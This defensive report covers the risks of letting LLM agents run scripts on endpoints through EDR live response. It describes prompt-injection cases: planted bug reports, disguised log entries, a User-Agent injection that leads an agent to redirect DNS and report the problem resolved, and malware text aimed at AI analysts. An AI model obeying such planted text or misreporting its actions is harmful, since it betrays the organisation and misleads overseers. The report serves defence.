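# Security risks of letting LLM agents run programs and scripts on endpoints

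## Background: agents, endpoints and permissions

A large language model produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop, carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results to it. Some agents only search the web or sort email. Others have permission to run commands, scripts and compiled programs on laptops and servers. Programmers use these agents to write and test code, and security teams have begun to use them to investigate suspected attacks.

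When an LLM agent has permission to run programs on an endpoint, its next action depends on the text the model has just received, and an attacker may have written part of that text. Most other programs with rights on a computer follow code that was written in advance and that other people can read. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent this permission therefore needs to know what the agent could do with it, who else could steer the agent, how often the agent goes wrong, and which limits still hold when it does.

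### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. This software, called the harness, also assembles the model's input and executes its tool calls, which it can refuse.

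In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the inner workings of Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. Bolin uses the example of a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Before the model receives this request, the harness assembles a much longer text, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the files and network access available to the agent, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. This whole text is the context, from which the model computes its reply.

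The first reply is a tool call, a structured request to run the function named "shell" with a command that prints the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command on the programmer's computer and appends the call and its output to the context. It then sends the whole context back to the model, which can use the README's contents to request the next action, perhaps an edit. The loop stops when the model replies with plain text and no tool call.

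Real tasks take several such cycles. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Nobody types anything between the request and the report. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way.

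The model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and the contents of files, which a stranger may have written, as one sequence of text. Bolin explains that each item in the initial prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the role is just another input, and nothing in the loop forces the model to give the item that weight. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that each call Copilot makes to the model includes all earlier tool calls and their results, so a file that the agent read in the first minute can still influence a command an hour later. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. An instruction like "leave the production servers alone", typed at the start of a long session, is therefore a weak safeguard.

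The loop offers a better place for a safeguard, because the model only generates tool calls and the harness has to execute them. Anthropic lets developers run their own code before a tool call is executed. If that code blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A privilege boundary is a point like this, where a system other than the model decides whether to allow an action. The harness is one such boundary, and the operating system and the remote service that receives a command can each provide another.

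### Endpoints and live response

An endpoint is a computer that people or services use directly, such as a laptop, a workstation or a server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts a sensor on each endpoint. The sensor reports activity to a central console and accepts commands from it. In October 2021, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to adopt EDR. Its memo, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), describes EDR as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities".

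Automated response on endpoints predates language models. In a rules-based system, someone specifies a condition and an action, and the same condition triggers the same action every time. An agent replaces the rule with a model's choice, so it can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody can list in advance what it will do.

Analysts in the security operations centre (SOC) use the console to investigate and respond to alerts. An alert alone rarely shows whether an attack is under way, so they usually need more evidence from the machine. They can get it through live response, an EDR function that lets an operator run commands or scripts on a remote machine. When Microsoft announced a preview of live response for its EDR product, now called Defender for Endpoint, it gave the example of an attacker compromising an executive's laptop on a hotel's wi-fi. Without remote access, the security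 team might be unable to examine the laptop until she returned to the office.

Microsoft divides Defender's live response commands into a basic and an advanced set, and an analyst's assigned role determines which commands they can use. The basic set includes listing running processes, finding files and downloading them. The advanced set lets an analyst run scripts, copy files onto the machine and remediate threats found there. Even the basic commands can expose sensitive data, since a downloaded file may contain passwords or customer records. Scripts must be in a library shared by the whole organisation before they can be run. Those written in PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows, also need a digital signature unless an administrator has switched that requirement off. The console logs every command in a session, but cancelling a command there does not stop it on the device,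 so a change that has already started may continue.

In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, makes the case for giving this work to agents. Analysts face high volumes of alerts, and AI could sort them, reduce manual searching, and combine alerts, logs and forensic traces into a coherent explanation of an incident. When several incidents overlap, it could run several playbooks (prepared sequences of response steps) in parallel and "at machine speed". Speed is especially valuable on endpoints because an intruder on one laptop can move to other machines while an alert waits in a queue, and some evidence, such as a running process or an open network connection, disappears when the process ends. These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but the agency illustrates its case for security operations centres with a scenario,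 not results from a working deployment. It also makes human approval a condition for high-impact or state-changing actions.

The same agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, is much more cautious in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. That advice is hard to reconcile with an agent that can run any script on any company laptop. Listing the processes on a machine might count as low-risk, but cutting a colleague's laptop off the network in the middle of a customer call would not. A security team that takes both documents seriously cannot grant "live response" as a single permission and has to consider each action it includes separately.

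### Least privilege and the confused deputy

That kind of itemising follows the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their example was the military "need-to-know" rule, under which officers with a security clearance may read only the secret documents their duties call for. They were concerned with mistakes at least as much as with attacks. A program with few privileges does little damage when it fails, and when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

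To apply least privilege, whoever sets the permissions must know what the task is. This is reasonable for a phone app, because the app has a fixed purpose and its developer can choose permissions to match. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed purpose. Its task comes from a request in ordinary language, which the user may change in the next sentence. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a code-hosting site. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs no other access to GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The smallest sufficient set of permissions can't be determined until the task is known, which is a problem for an administrator who sets permissions weeks ahead, though less so where tasks repeat, as many SOC tasks do.

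Excess privilege creates a different sort of problem when someone else can direct its use. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In the story, Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Although the user didn't have permission to write to that file, the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

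Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the extra right. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which authority to use for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for writing to it to pass to the compiler.

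A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. Agents fit this description well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to change files on company devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is entitled to have them deleted.

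Unlike that insider, an attacker using indirect prompt injection does not need to talk to the agent. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated the technique with text placed where an application was likely to retrieve it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists web pages, retrieved documents and tool call results among the untrusted data that can carry such instructions.

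### Coding agents and SOC agents

Agents run code on endpoints in two settings that differ in who bears the risk. A coding agent such as Codex CLI works on its user's own machine. The person who sets the task usually owns the files, is at the keyboard and will notice if the project stops working. The agent generally has that person's permissions. Untrusted input reaches it through the web pages it reads, the libraries it installs and the bug reports that strangers file.

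A SOC agent runs scripts on other people's machines through an EDR console. The colleague whose laptop it examines did not ask for the work and may not know about it. The agent's reach, meaning the machines and data it could affect and the actions it could take with the rights it holds, can extend to every endpoint with the EDR sensor. Its input is also inherently less trustworthy, because its job is largely to read files, commands and logs from machines where an attacker may have been active.

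Coding agents and SOC agents also differ in accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and called it the unit of accountability. A coding agent that uses its user's account is not a separate principal, so the operating system's records may attribute the agent's commands to the user. If the organisation gives a SOC agent its own console account instead of an analyst's login, the agent's commands appear under its own name.

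Much of the public evidence about agents that run code comes from the first setting. The agent loop is the same in both settings, and text in the context can redirect it in the same way. Failure rates from the first setting are a less reliable guide to the second, because the tasks, the tools and the people watching are different.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company has 2,000 endpoints, each with an EDR sensor, and its SOC receives 200 alerts a day, of which about 10 need action. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each alert, a day's alerts would take 50 hours, or the full shifts of more than six people. About 95% of that time would go to alerts that needed no action, which makes an agent attractive.

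The agent receives an alert about a suspicious script on a laptop and must collect evidence. Depending on what it finds, it may have to stop the process and disconnect the laptop from the network. This is an ordinary situation. Microsoft's *Introduction* to managing devices in Defender gives a trainee analyst alerts about a suspicious PowerShell command line, and has the analyst open a remote session to run a custom script that gathers more forensic information.

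The agent's three jobs require different rights. Collecting evidence may not require a remote shell, since Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists collecting an investigation package separately from starting a live response session. Stopping the process changes the state of the laptop and can destroy evidence if done too early. Isolating the laptop interrupts the user's work. Defender's live response has an isolation command only for macOS, so on a Windows laptop the agent would need access to another console function.

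The agent may mistakenly isolate a laptop whose owner was running a harmless administrative script, or it may dismiss one of the ten alerts that mattered and leave an intruder in place. To decide whether to isolate the laptop or dismiss the alert, it has to read the suspicious script, and if the alert is genuine, the attacker wrote that script.

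## What permission to run code actually gives an agent

A list of an agent's tools doesn't reliably show what the agent can do. Each tool call passes through several other systems before it takes effect on a laptop, and those systems may use different identities. The agent's authority depends on which account runs the command and on what could block it along the way.

### One command, from model to laptop

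Suppose the agent at the invented company with 2,000 endpoints next tries to run an evidence-gathering script on the laptop that raised the alert. The model generates a tool call containing the laptop's name, the script's name and some parameters. This call is only text and carries no permissions. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so the model might not generate the call, but that training is no substitute for an authorisation check. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, if a guard denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

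The harness receives the tool call and passes it to the tool unless somebody has written a rule to block it. The harness runs under some account, often a service account on a company server.

The tool turns the agent's call into a request to the EDR console, but it can allow much less than the console does. The security company CrowdStrike publishes a connector that lets agents use its live response function, Real Time Response. According to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response*, the connector's command tools accept only read-only commands, such as listing processes or displaying a file, and work on one machine at a time.

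But the tool has to present a credential to the console, and the credential may allow more than the tool does. One of the connector's tools only lists the files that a session has extracted, yet it needs write permission for Real Time Response. Mintlify's guide to PowerShell commands for the same product lists deleting and copying files among the actions that write permission allows. An administrator who gives the credential enough permission for every tool to work therefore also lets it delete files on endpoints. This does no harm while the credential stays inside the connector. But if the agent can also run commands on the server where the credential is stored, it may be able to read the credential and use it to send requests to the console that the connector never would.

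The console checks the credential, the role attached to it and the machine named in the request. For most live response commands, this is the most important check. But it can't distinguish a request prompted by an analyst's instruction from one prompted by a line in an attacker's file, because both are authorised and come from an authorised identity.

The sensor on the laptop accepts the command because it came from the console. On Windows, Defender's main sensor service starts a child process for the session, according to Appel's *How to troubleshoot Live Response in Defender for Endpoint*. Security teams already treat this trust as a risk. Splunk's rule *Windows Crowdstrike RTR Script Execution* detects scripts started through Real Time Response, because an intruder who gets into the console can run commands on any machine the console manages.

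The operating system makes the last check, and it checks only the permissions of the account the new process runs under. In live response, this is usually the most powerful account on the machine. The process can open any file that account may open, regardless of who the analyst is, which agent is involved or what role the agent has in the console.

These checks also have to happen at the right time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that some systems check an agent's rights only once, at startup, which lets an attacker exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Microsoft recommends that every downstream service check the role and scope again on each call, because any service that assumes an earlier one has already checked becomes the weakest point.

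### Four grades of execution right

"Permission to run code" covers at least four different rights. From least to most powerful, they are the rights to run a fixed read-only query, a vetted script with limited parameters, an arbitrary script, and an uploaded binary.

With a **fixed read-only query**, such as listing the running processes, someone else has written the command and the agent only chooses when to run it and on which machine. The word "read-only" can mislead, because CrowdStrike's read-only set also includes a command that displays the contents of a file. If the agent can choose any path and the session's account can open any file, the agent can read every unencrypted password on the disk into its context without changing anything on the machine.

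A **vetted script with limited parameters** can change the machine, but only in ways that a reviewer has had the chance to consider. The agent supplies values, such as the name of a process, but cannot alter the code. In Defender's live response, Microsoft forbids five characters in these values, including the semicolon and the ampersand, which command languages use to attach one command to another. This blocks that technique, but not harmful values that contain only ordinary letters. A script that stops whatever process the agent names will stop the payroll database as readily as malware, so the reviewer has to consider every value the script would accept.

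The review also stops being reliable if somebody can replace the script. A person who uploads a file to Defender's script library can overwrite an existing file with the same name. Microsoft requires uploaders to have the permission to manage security settings when they upload from inside a live response session, but not when they upload from the library's management page. The signature requirement covers PowerShell scripts but not scripts in Bash, the usual command language on Linux. An agent that may run only one named script can therefore run whatever code currently has that name.

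With an **arbitrary script**, the agent writes the code itself. The console approves one action, "run a script", whatever the script contains. The script can then do anything its account can do, including starting other programs such as the operating system's own administrative tools. It can copy a file to an outside server, delete the file, stop a process or switch off the network connection, even if the console has a separate permission for each of these actions and the agent has none of those permissions.

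An agent that can run code can also read secrets. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, spent six months assessing AI agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the team found access tokens in code repositories, saved command histories, configuration files and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Each token gives access to another system. Permission to run arbitrary scripts on an administrator's laptop may therefore let an agent reach servers that nobody mentioned when granting it, while the same permission on a receptionist's laptop may give access to very little.

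A script still cannot connect to a machine that the network blocks, or log in where it has found no credentials. Defender also limits each script to 30 minutes, but a script can schedule another program to start later, so its effects can continue after the session ends.

An **uploaded binary** is a compiled program that the agent sends to the machine and starts. It usually runs under the same account as a script would, with the same rights. It ranks above a script because people can read a script before it runs, while a compiled program takes specialist analysis, and because controls designed for scripts, such as the PowerShell signature check, don't apply to it. An arbitrary script can usually download and start a binary anyway, so blocking uploads from an agent that already writes its own scripts adds little protection unless the endpoint blocks unknown programs.

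A tool's grade depends on what it can cause to run, not on its name. NVIDIA's red team warns that package installers and test runners, which developers often put on a list of safe commands, amount to arbitrary execution when an attacker influences their input, because both run code supplied by others. A tool that only writes files can have the same effect if it can write to a configuration file that another program executes. On Windows endpoints, the registry, a central database of settings, includes a list of programs to start at login, so permission to edit the registry is close to permission to run programs.

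### How two products divide the rights

CrowdStrike's *RTR Scripts* describes three levels of access. The read-only level allows users to list files and processes and query the registry. The active responder level also allows them to operate on files, control processes and edit the registry. The administrator level adds the ability to run scripts and put files on the machine.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. RubyDoc.info's *Falcon::RealTimeResponse*, a reference for Ruby programmers who use the product, lists the command for running scripts among the active responder's commands, along with those for killing processes, copying the machine's memory and shutting it down. This is probably because each script has a sharing setting. According to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin*, a private script is available only to the person who uploaded it, a group script to all administrators,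 and a public script to active responders as well. If so, active responders can run vetted scripts, and they gain another whenever an administrator makes one public. Administrators also have a command for running executables, according to RubyDoc.info's *Falcon::RealTimeResponseAdmin*.

Mintlify's guide lists killing a process as an administrator permission, while the Ruby reference gives it to active responders. A team that relies on the difference between the two levels should try the command with the agent's own key on a test machine.

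In addition to the role, CrowdStrike checks a response policy, which administrators attach to a group of machines. The policy has separate switches for custom scripts, running any executable, sending files and extracting files. A company could use these to allow custom scripts on laptops and block them on servers. However, the connector that limits an agent to read-only commands also has a module that can update response policies and change which groups they apply to, according to PyPI's *falcon mcp*. If the agent's key covers that module, the agent can remove a restriction on its own role, so an inventory of its rights has to include any right to change them.

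Microsoft Defender has two live response permissions, basic and advanced. The advanced one includes both uploading files and running scripts, so it covers vetted scripts, arbitrary scripts and binaries. Which of these an agent can actually run depends mostly on whether it can add files to the library. The agent in the example may only need to collect an investigation package, which comes under a different permission named "Alerts", although that permission also lets the agent manage alerts.

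Microsoft found this division too coarse and later added a separate permission for collecting files. It did so partly because analysts who only needed to download a file had to be given the advanced permission, which Microsoft acknowledged sometimes gave them broader access than necessary. Live response on servers also has its own switch, which only administrators and people who can manage the portal's settings can turn on. The switch applies to every operator, so a company whose analysts need live response on servers cannot use it to block only the agent.

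None of these roles determines which account a session runs under on the endpoint. Broadcom's *Which Admin Role is Used in Live Response Session* states that sessions in Carbon Black, a competing product, run as SYSTEM on Windows and as root on macOS and Linux. Root has full control of a macOS or Linux system. A Microsoft employee who posts as kobulloc-MSFT (2024) describes SYSTEM as more powerful than an administrator account, with unrestricted access to everything on the local machine.

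The evidence for Defender is weaker. In the forum discussion *Running a powershell script through a live response session* (2022), a user reports that the shell runs as SYSTEM. The user had installed a signing certificate for one Windows user account, and live response rejected the signed script because SYSTEM had to trust the certificate too. CrowdStrike does not mention an account in its description of its three levels. A team can check any product by opening a session and running a command that prints the current account name. If the account is SYSTEM, the agent's role in the console is the main restriction on it, and a role that allows arbitrary scripts removes most of that restriction.

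### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can use the console with its user's rights, a shared service account or its own identity. Microsoft observes in its guidance on agent identity that teams consistently fail to specify which of these applies, and only discover the problem during an incident, when nobody can establish who authorised an action. Microsoft's live response API accepts either a permission that belongs to an application or one that a signed-in user delegates to it.

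An agent that acts with its **user's rights** can do no more than that user could do. A junior analyst who cannot isolate a server cannot get the agent to do it either. This is the most direct remedy for the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program to use authority they lack. But a user's rights cover their whole job, so the agent can receive more than it needs for one task. A senior analyst who asks for a list of processes may lend the agent the right to run scripts on every machine in the company.

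This arrangement also fails if the agent uses one person's rights for another person's request. NVIDIA's red team found several agents that held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network. Anyone who could message such an agent could act as the person whose credentials it held. In a SOC, an alert may start the agent automatically with no user involved, and the company still has to decide whose rights the agent will use.

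A **shared service account** solves that problem with little effort, often with a key that already exists. Thinkst Canary sells decoy files that raise an alert when an intruder opens them. To plant them through CrowdStrike, Thinkst Canary's *Deploying Canarytokens using CrowdStrike Falcon* has the customer create a key with read and write permission for Real Time Response, plus write permission at the administrator level. Those permissions are reasonable because the integration uploads and runs scripts. If an engineer in a hurry gave the same key to an agent, the agent could also run its own scripts on any machine whose response policy allows them.

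If the decoy software and the agent shared a key, nobody could tell from the key alone which had run a command, and withdrawing it would stop both. Microsoft warns that shared secrets remove accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents or never change.

An agent with its **own identity** has an account that nothing else uses. Microsoft recommends giving this account a named owner, a documented purpose and roles that match single tasks. A separate account keeps the agent's commands separate in the log and lets the company disable the agent without breaking anything else. This is the most workable of the three arrangements for a SOC agent that often starts without a user.

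An agent with its own rights is still open to the confused deputy problem, because anyone who can instruct the agent can use those rights. When a person makes a request, the system therefore has to check that person's rights as well as the agent's, and the log should record both names.

Separate identities also don't stop permissions from growing. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent read access, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than the fixes require. Permissions can also create more risk together than any one does alone. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository may look low-risk in each system, but it can combine data and actions across them in ways nobody approved.

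### The patching agent and the firewall logs

A request can pass every check and still be wrong. In a hypothetical example from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, an insider without the necessary rights asks a patching agent to patch all endpoints and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

The harness in such a system would accept the request because the insider is an employee who may use the agent. The model would probably not flag it, because an administrator would also write "clean up" about old files that take up space. The management system would allow it because the agent may change files on every device, and the operating system would allow it because the agent's account may delete logs. These checks cover the agent's authority, but none of them tests whether the insider may delete the logs.

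Firewall logs record which network connections a machine allowed or blocked, so deleting them can remove the traces of an intrusion from every endpoint at once. The remaining record would show a trusted update agent changing files during routine maintenance. The same guidance describes this effect in another scenario, in which an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

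The insider did not need malware, a stolen password or a planted instruction. Two changes could have prevented the deletion. One was to have the agent act with the insider's rights, so that the system would have refused to delete the logs. It would presumably have refused to install the patch too, which may be right when someone outside the IT group asks for it.

The other change is to narrow what the agent is allowed to execute. Installing an approved patch doesn't require the agent to choose which files to change or delete. If the tool accepts only the identifier of an approved patch, no one can use it to request the deletion. Blocking access to the log folder is a much weaker safeguard when the agent can run arbitrary scripts as SYSTEM, since SYSTEM can generally change the block. Giving the agent its own identity would have improved the record of the deletion without preventing it.

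### Taking an inventory of reach

A team can work out what an agent can access and do by starting with its credential. The team lists every permission the credential carries, including those no current tool uses, and every machine where they apply. It then identifies the account that runs the commands, the data and stored secrets that account can open, and which of the four execution grades the agent has in practice. Finally, it checks where the machines can send data, whether the agent can alter scripts, policies or roles, and when the permission ends.

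In the invented company, one proposal is a standing role that lets the agent run arbitrary scripts on all 2,000 machines. Another is a grant to run arbitrary scripts on one laptop, which expires after 30 minutes. Multiplying machines by hours of access gives a crude measure of exposure. The standing role gives the agent 48,000 machine-hours a day, and a short grant gives it half a machine-hour. A short grant for each of the ten alerts a day that need action would total 5 machine-hours, and one for each of the 200 daily alerts would total 100.

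The measure is crude because damage doesn't grow evenly with time. Half an hour is enough to copy many files, and one administrator's password may matter more than a thousand ordinary laptops. The standing role adds the risk that a single wrong decision affects the whole company, for example if the agent mistakes a legitimate program for malware and removes it everywhere.

How fast that could happen depends on the product. An administrator can send one command to a batch of machines through CrowdStrike, whose *Automate Response* advertises file remediation across thousands of endpoints. Mintlify's guide describes an option to queue commands for offline machines and run them when the machines reconnect, so a mistake may reach a laptop the next morning unless someone removes the command from the queue. In Defender, a user can run at most five sessions at once. If each took two minutes, one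 account would need more than 13 hours to work through 2,000 machines, which gives people some time to notice. The limit for the whole organisation is 50 concurrent sessions, and using all of them would shorten the job to 80 minutes.

| What the grant exposes | Standing role, 2,000 machines | 30-minute grant, one laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that one wrong decision can change | All of them | One, plus any that its stored credentials open |
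| Readable files | Those of every employee | Those on that laptop |
| Stored secrets | Every token and password that scripts can read on any machine | Those that scripts can read on that laptop |
| When someone could misuse the right | At any time | During the 30 minutes |
| What remains after the permission ends | Changes, scheduled programs and copied secrets across the company | The same, starting from one laptop |

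The short grant limits exposure only if the console or another system outside the model restricts the credential to that laptop and revokes it on time. If the credential still works on 2,000 machines and the agent has only been told to use one, the company has the exposure in the middle column. Even a properly enforced grant carries a risk, because it gives the agent its most powerful right on the machine whose files it has least reason to trust.

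## How untrusted material steers an agent's actions

A file on a compromised laptop can influence an agent once the harness copies the file's contents into the model's context, alongside the analyst's request and the company's rules.

### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database executes as part of the command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command.

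David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent remedy. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and nothing in that sequence enforces which tokens have authority. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy that its engineers could have fixed. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can reduce the risk but probably can't remove it.

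Developers use tags to mark the role of each part of a model's context, and they train models to give tool output less authority than a user's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of the text. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect.

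The researchers then wrapped real users' messages in tool tags, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. Across four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that these messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output, so the tags did not determine how the models represented the messages. Stating that a passage came from the user also made it register more strongly as user text. When the researchers tried to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the attempts that registered most strongly as user text succeeded far more often than those that registered least strongly.

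An attacker controls the style and wording of the text, and in these four models the style had more influence than the tags, which the developer controls. This helps explain why training a model to refuse known attacks leaves it open to new ones. The models were of moderate size, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

### Orders, false facts and changed targets

Planted text can lead an agent to run something harmful in three ways. The simplest is a direct order. NVIDIA's red team tested this in *From Assistant to Adversary* by filing a bug report in a code repository it had created. The team claimed in the report that anyone who wanted to reproduce the bug had to run a certain command, which gave the team remote control of the machine. A demonstration agent that Anthropic had released with a warning to use it only in isolation ran the command when a user asked for help with the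 open bug reports. Cursor, a commercial coding agent, read the same report, warned its user and refused to run the command.

A false fact works differently because it gives the model a reason to act but leaves it to choose the action. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted text in cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate. Some of the text was openly labeled as an override. Other entries looked like ordinary error messages that ended with a documented fix and an invented procedure number. GPT-4o resisted one of the obvious entries in all five trials, but issued the command from a disguised one in all five. Devstral 2 justified a planted command by citing the logs as documentation of the fix.

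The same contrast appears in malware analysis. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions embedded in malicious files changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct verdicts to "benign", while a false cover story changed 30.

Third, untrusted material can change the argument or target of a legitimate command. NVIDIA's team used this method against Cursor. They opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and added their own package to the project's list of required libraries. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed the listed libraries to test the change, and the installation ran the team's program. Because installing libraries is a normal part of such a review, the pull request didn't need to contain an instruction to do anything suspicious.

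Each effect gets past a different safeguard. A model that refuses suspicious instructions may still act on a false fact. A list of approved commands may not block an approved command whose target has been changed.

Recognising an attack doesn't always remove its influence. In Shah's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one log entry as suspicious and removed a web address that would have leaked data, but still issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word, but in 31 of 160 trials it issued risky commands of its own. It issued no risky commands when the logs contained no planted text.

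### Why security evidence is different

A security operations center (SOC) agent can't avoid hostile text, because attackers write much of the evidence it examines. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that an attacker can write to a company's security logs without a password or internal access. The attacker only has to send a request to the company's public website, because the server records it. The same request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

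An attacker can deliver planted text to an agent in a security operations center (SOC) by triggering an alert, because the agent comes across the text when it investigates the suspicious activity. In other settings, the attacker has to hope that an agent will find the text.

A security tool can pass injected text to an agent even when it blocks the request that carried the text. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls GhostJacking. In one version, SC Media reports, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web firewall blocks and logs. The request's User-Agent header, which normally identifies the visitor's browser, contains an injection disguised as output from a security scanner.

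When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the planted text as a genuine finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, it then changes the company's DNS records, which direct visitors to the right server, so that the domain leads to the attacker instead. The agent reports the problem as resolved. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

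An agent without any tools can still do harm by misleading the people or agents that rely on it. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, a small model, synthetic logs and no ability to act. Direct orders never made it classify a malicious entry as benign, but a forged note from a SOC administrator often did. When they asked for a summary, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict worked best. The model usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, and it rarely called the attack benign outright. A monitoring system that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

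### The channels

Log fields are the best-documented channel. Pandey and Bhujang list web addresses, User-Agent headers, DNS names and attempted usernames among the fields an outsider can fill in. They didn't test command lines or file names, which an intruder on a laptop also controls. EDR sensors commonly record the full command line of each new process, including any text the intruder added. A listing of the downloads folder likewise gives the model any file names the intruder chose.

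A SOC agent that sorts the mailbox where employees report phishing reads email bodies, mostly from messages that someone already suspects. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists such mailboxes as exposed inputs, along with support tickets and vendor bulletins.

Attackers have also put text for AI analysts inside malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a sample that contained a direct order to ignore previous instructions. The order failed against some models. A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and lack of memory, formatted to imitate a harness's own messages. SentinelLABS believes they are meant to make an agent abandon its analysis, but reports no test of whether they work. It links the malware to North Korea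 with high confidence.

Tickets and error reports often come from outside the company. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps, accepts them from anyone who has a site's public identifier. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes an earlier Tenet demonstration in which a fake report led a coding agent to download and run a malicious package. According to the article, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

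Threat reports can steer an agent's actions even if they contain no instructions. A SOC agent might read a bulletin to find out which files or addresses to block. If someone has added a legitimate program to the bulletin's list of malware, the agent may remove that program from every machine.

Repository documentation can make a harmful step look routine. In a test by the AI Now Institute, the documentation presented a malicious script as part of the project's security checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

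The remaining channels belong to the agent system itself, which makes them easy to overlook. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes three of them:

- **Tool descriptions** explain to the model what each tool does. A malicious supplier can hide instructions there, and the model reads them along with the legitimate description.
- **Stored memory** carries notes from one session to the next. A document that the agent finds in a web search can corrupt these notes and influence an unrelated session weeks later.
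- **Messages from other agents** can spread an attack, because agents that work together often trust each other. One compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to the rest.

Chu gives these examples without naming the systems involved. The delay in the memory example would make an investigation particularly hard, because the session where the agent misbehaves may contain no hostile document.

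### LevelBlue's log-file demonstrations

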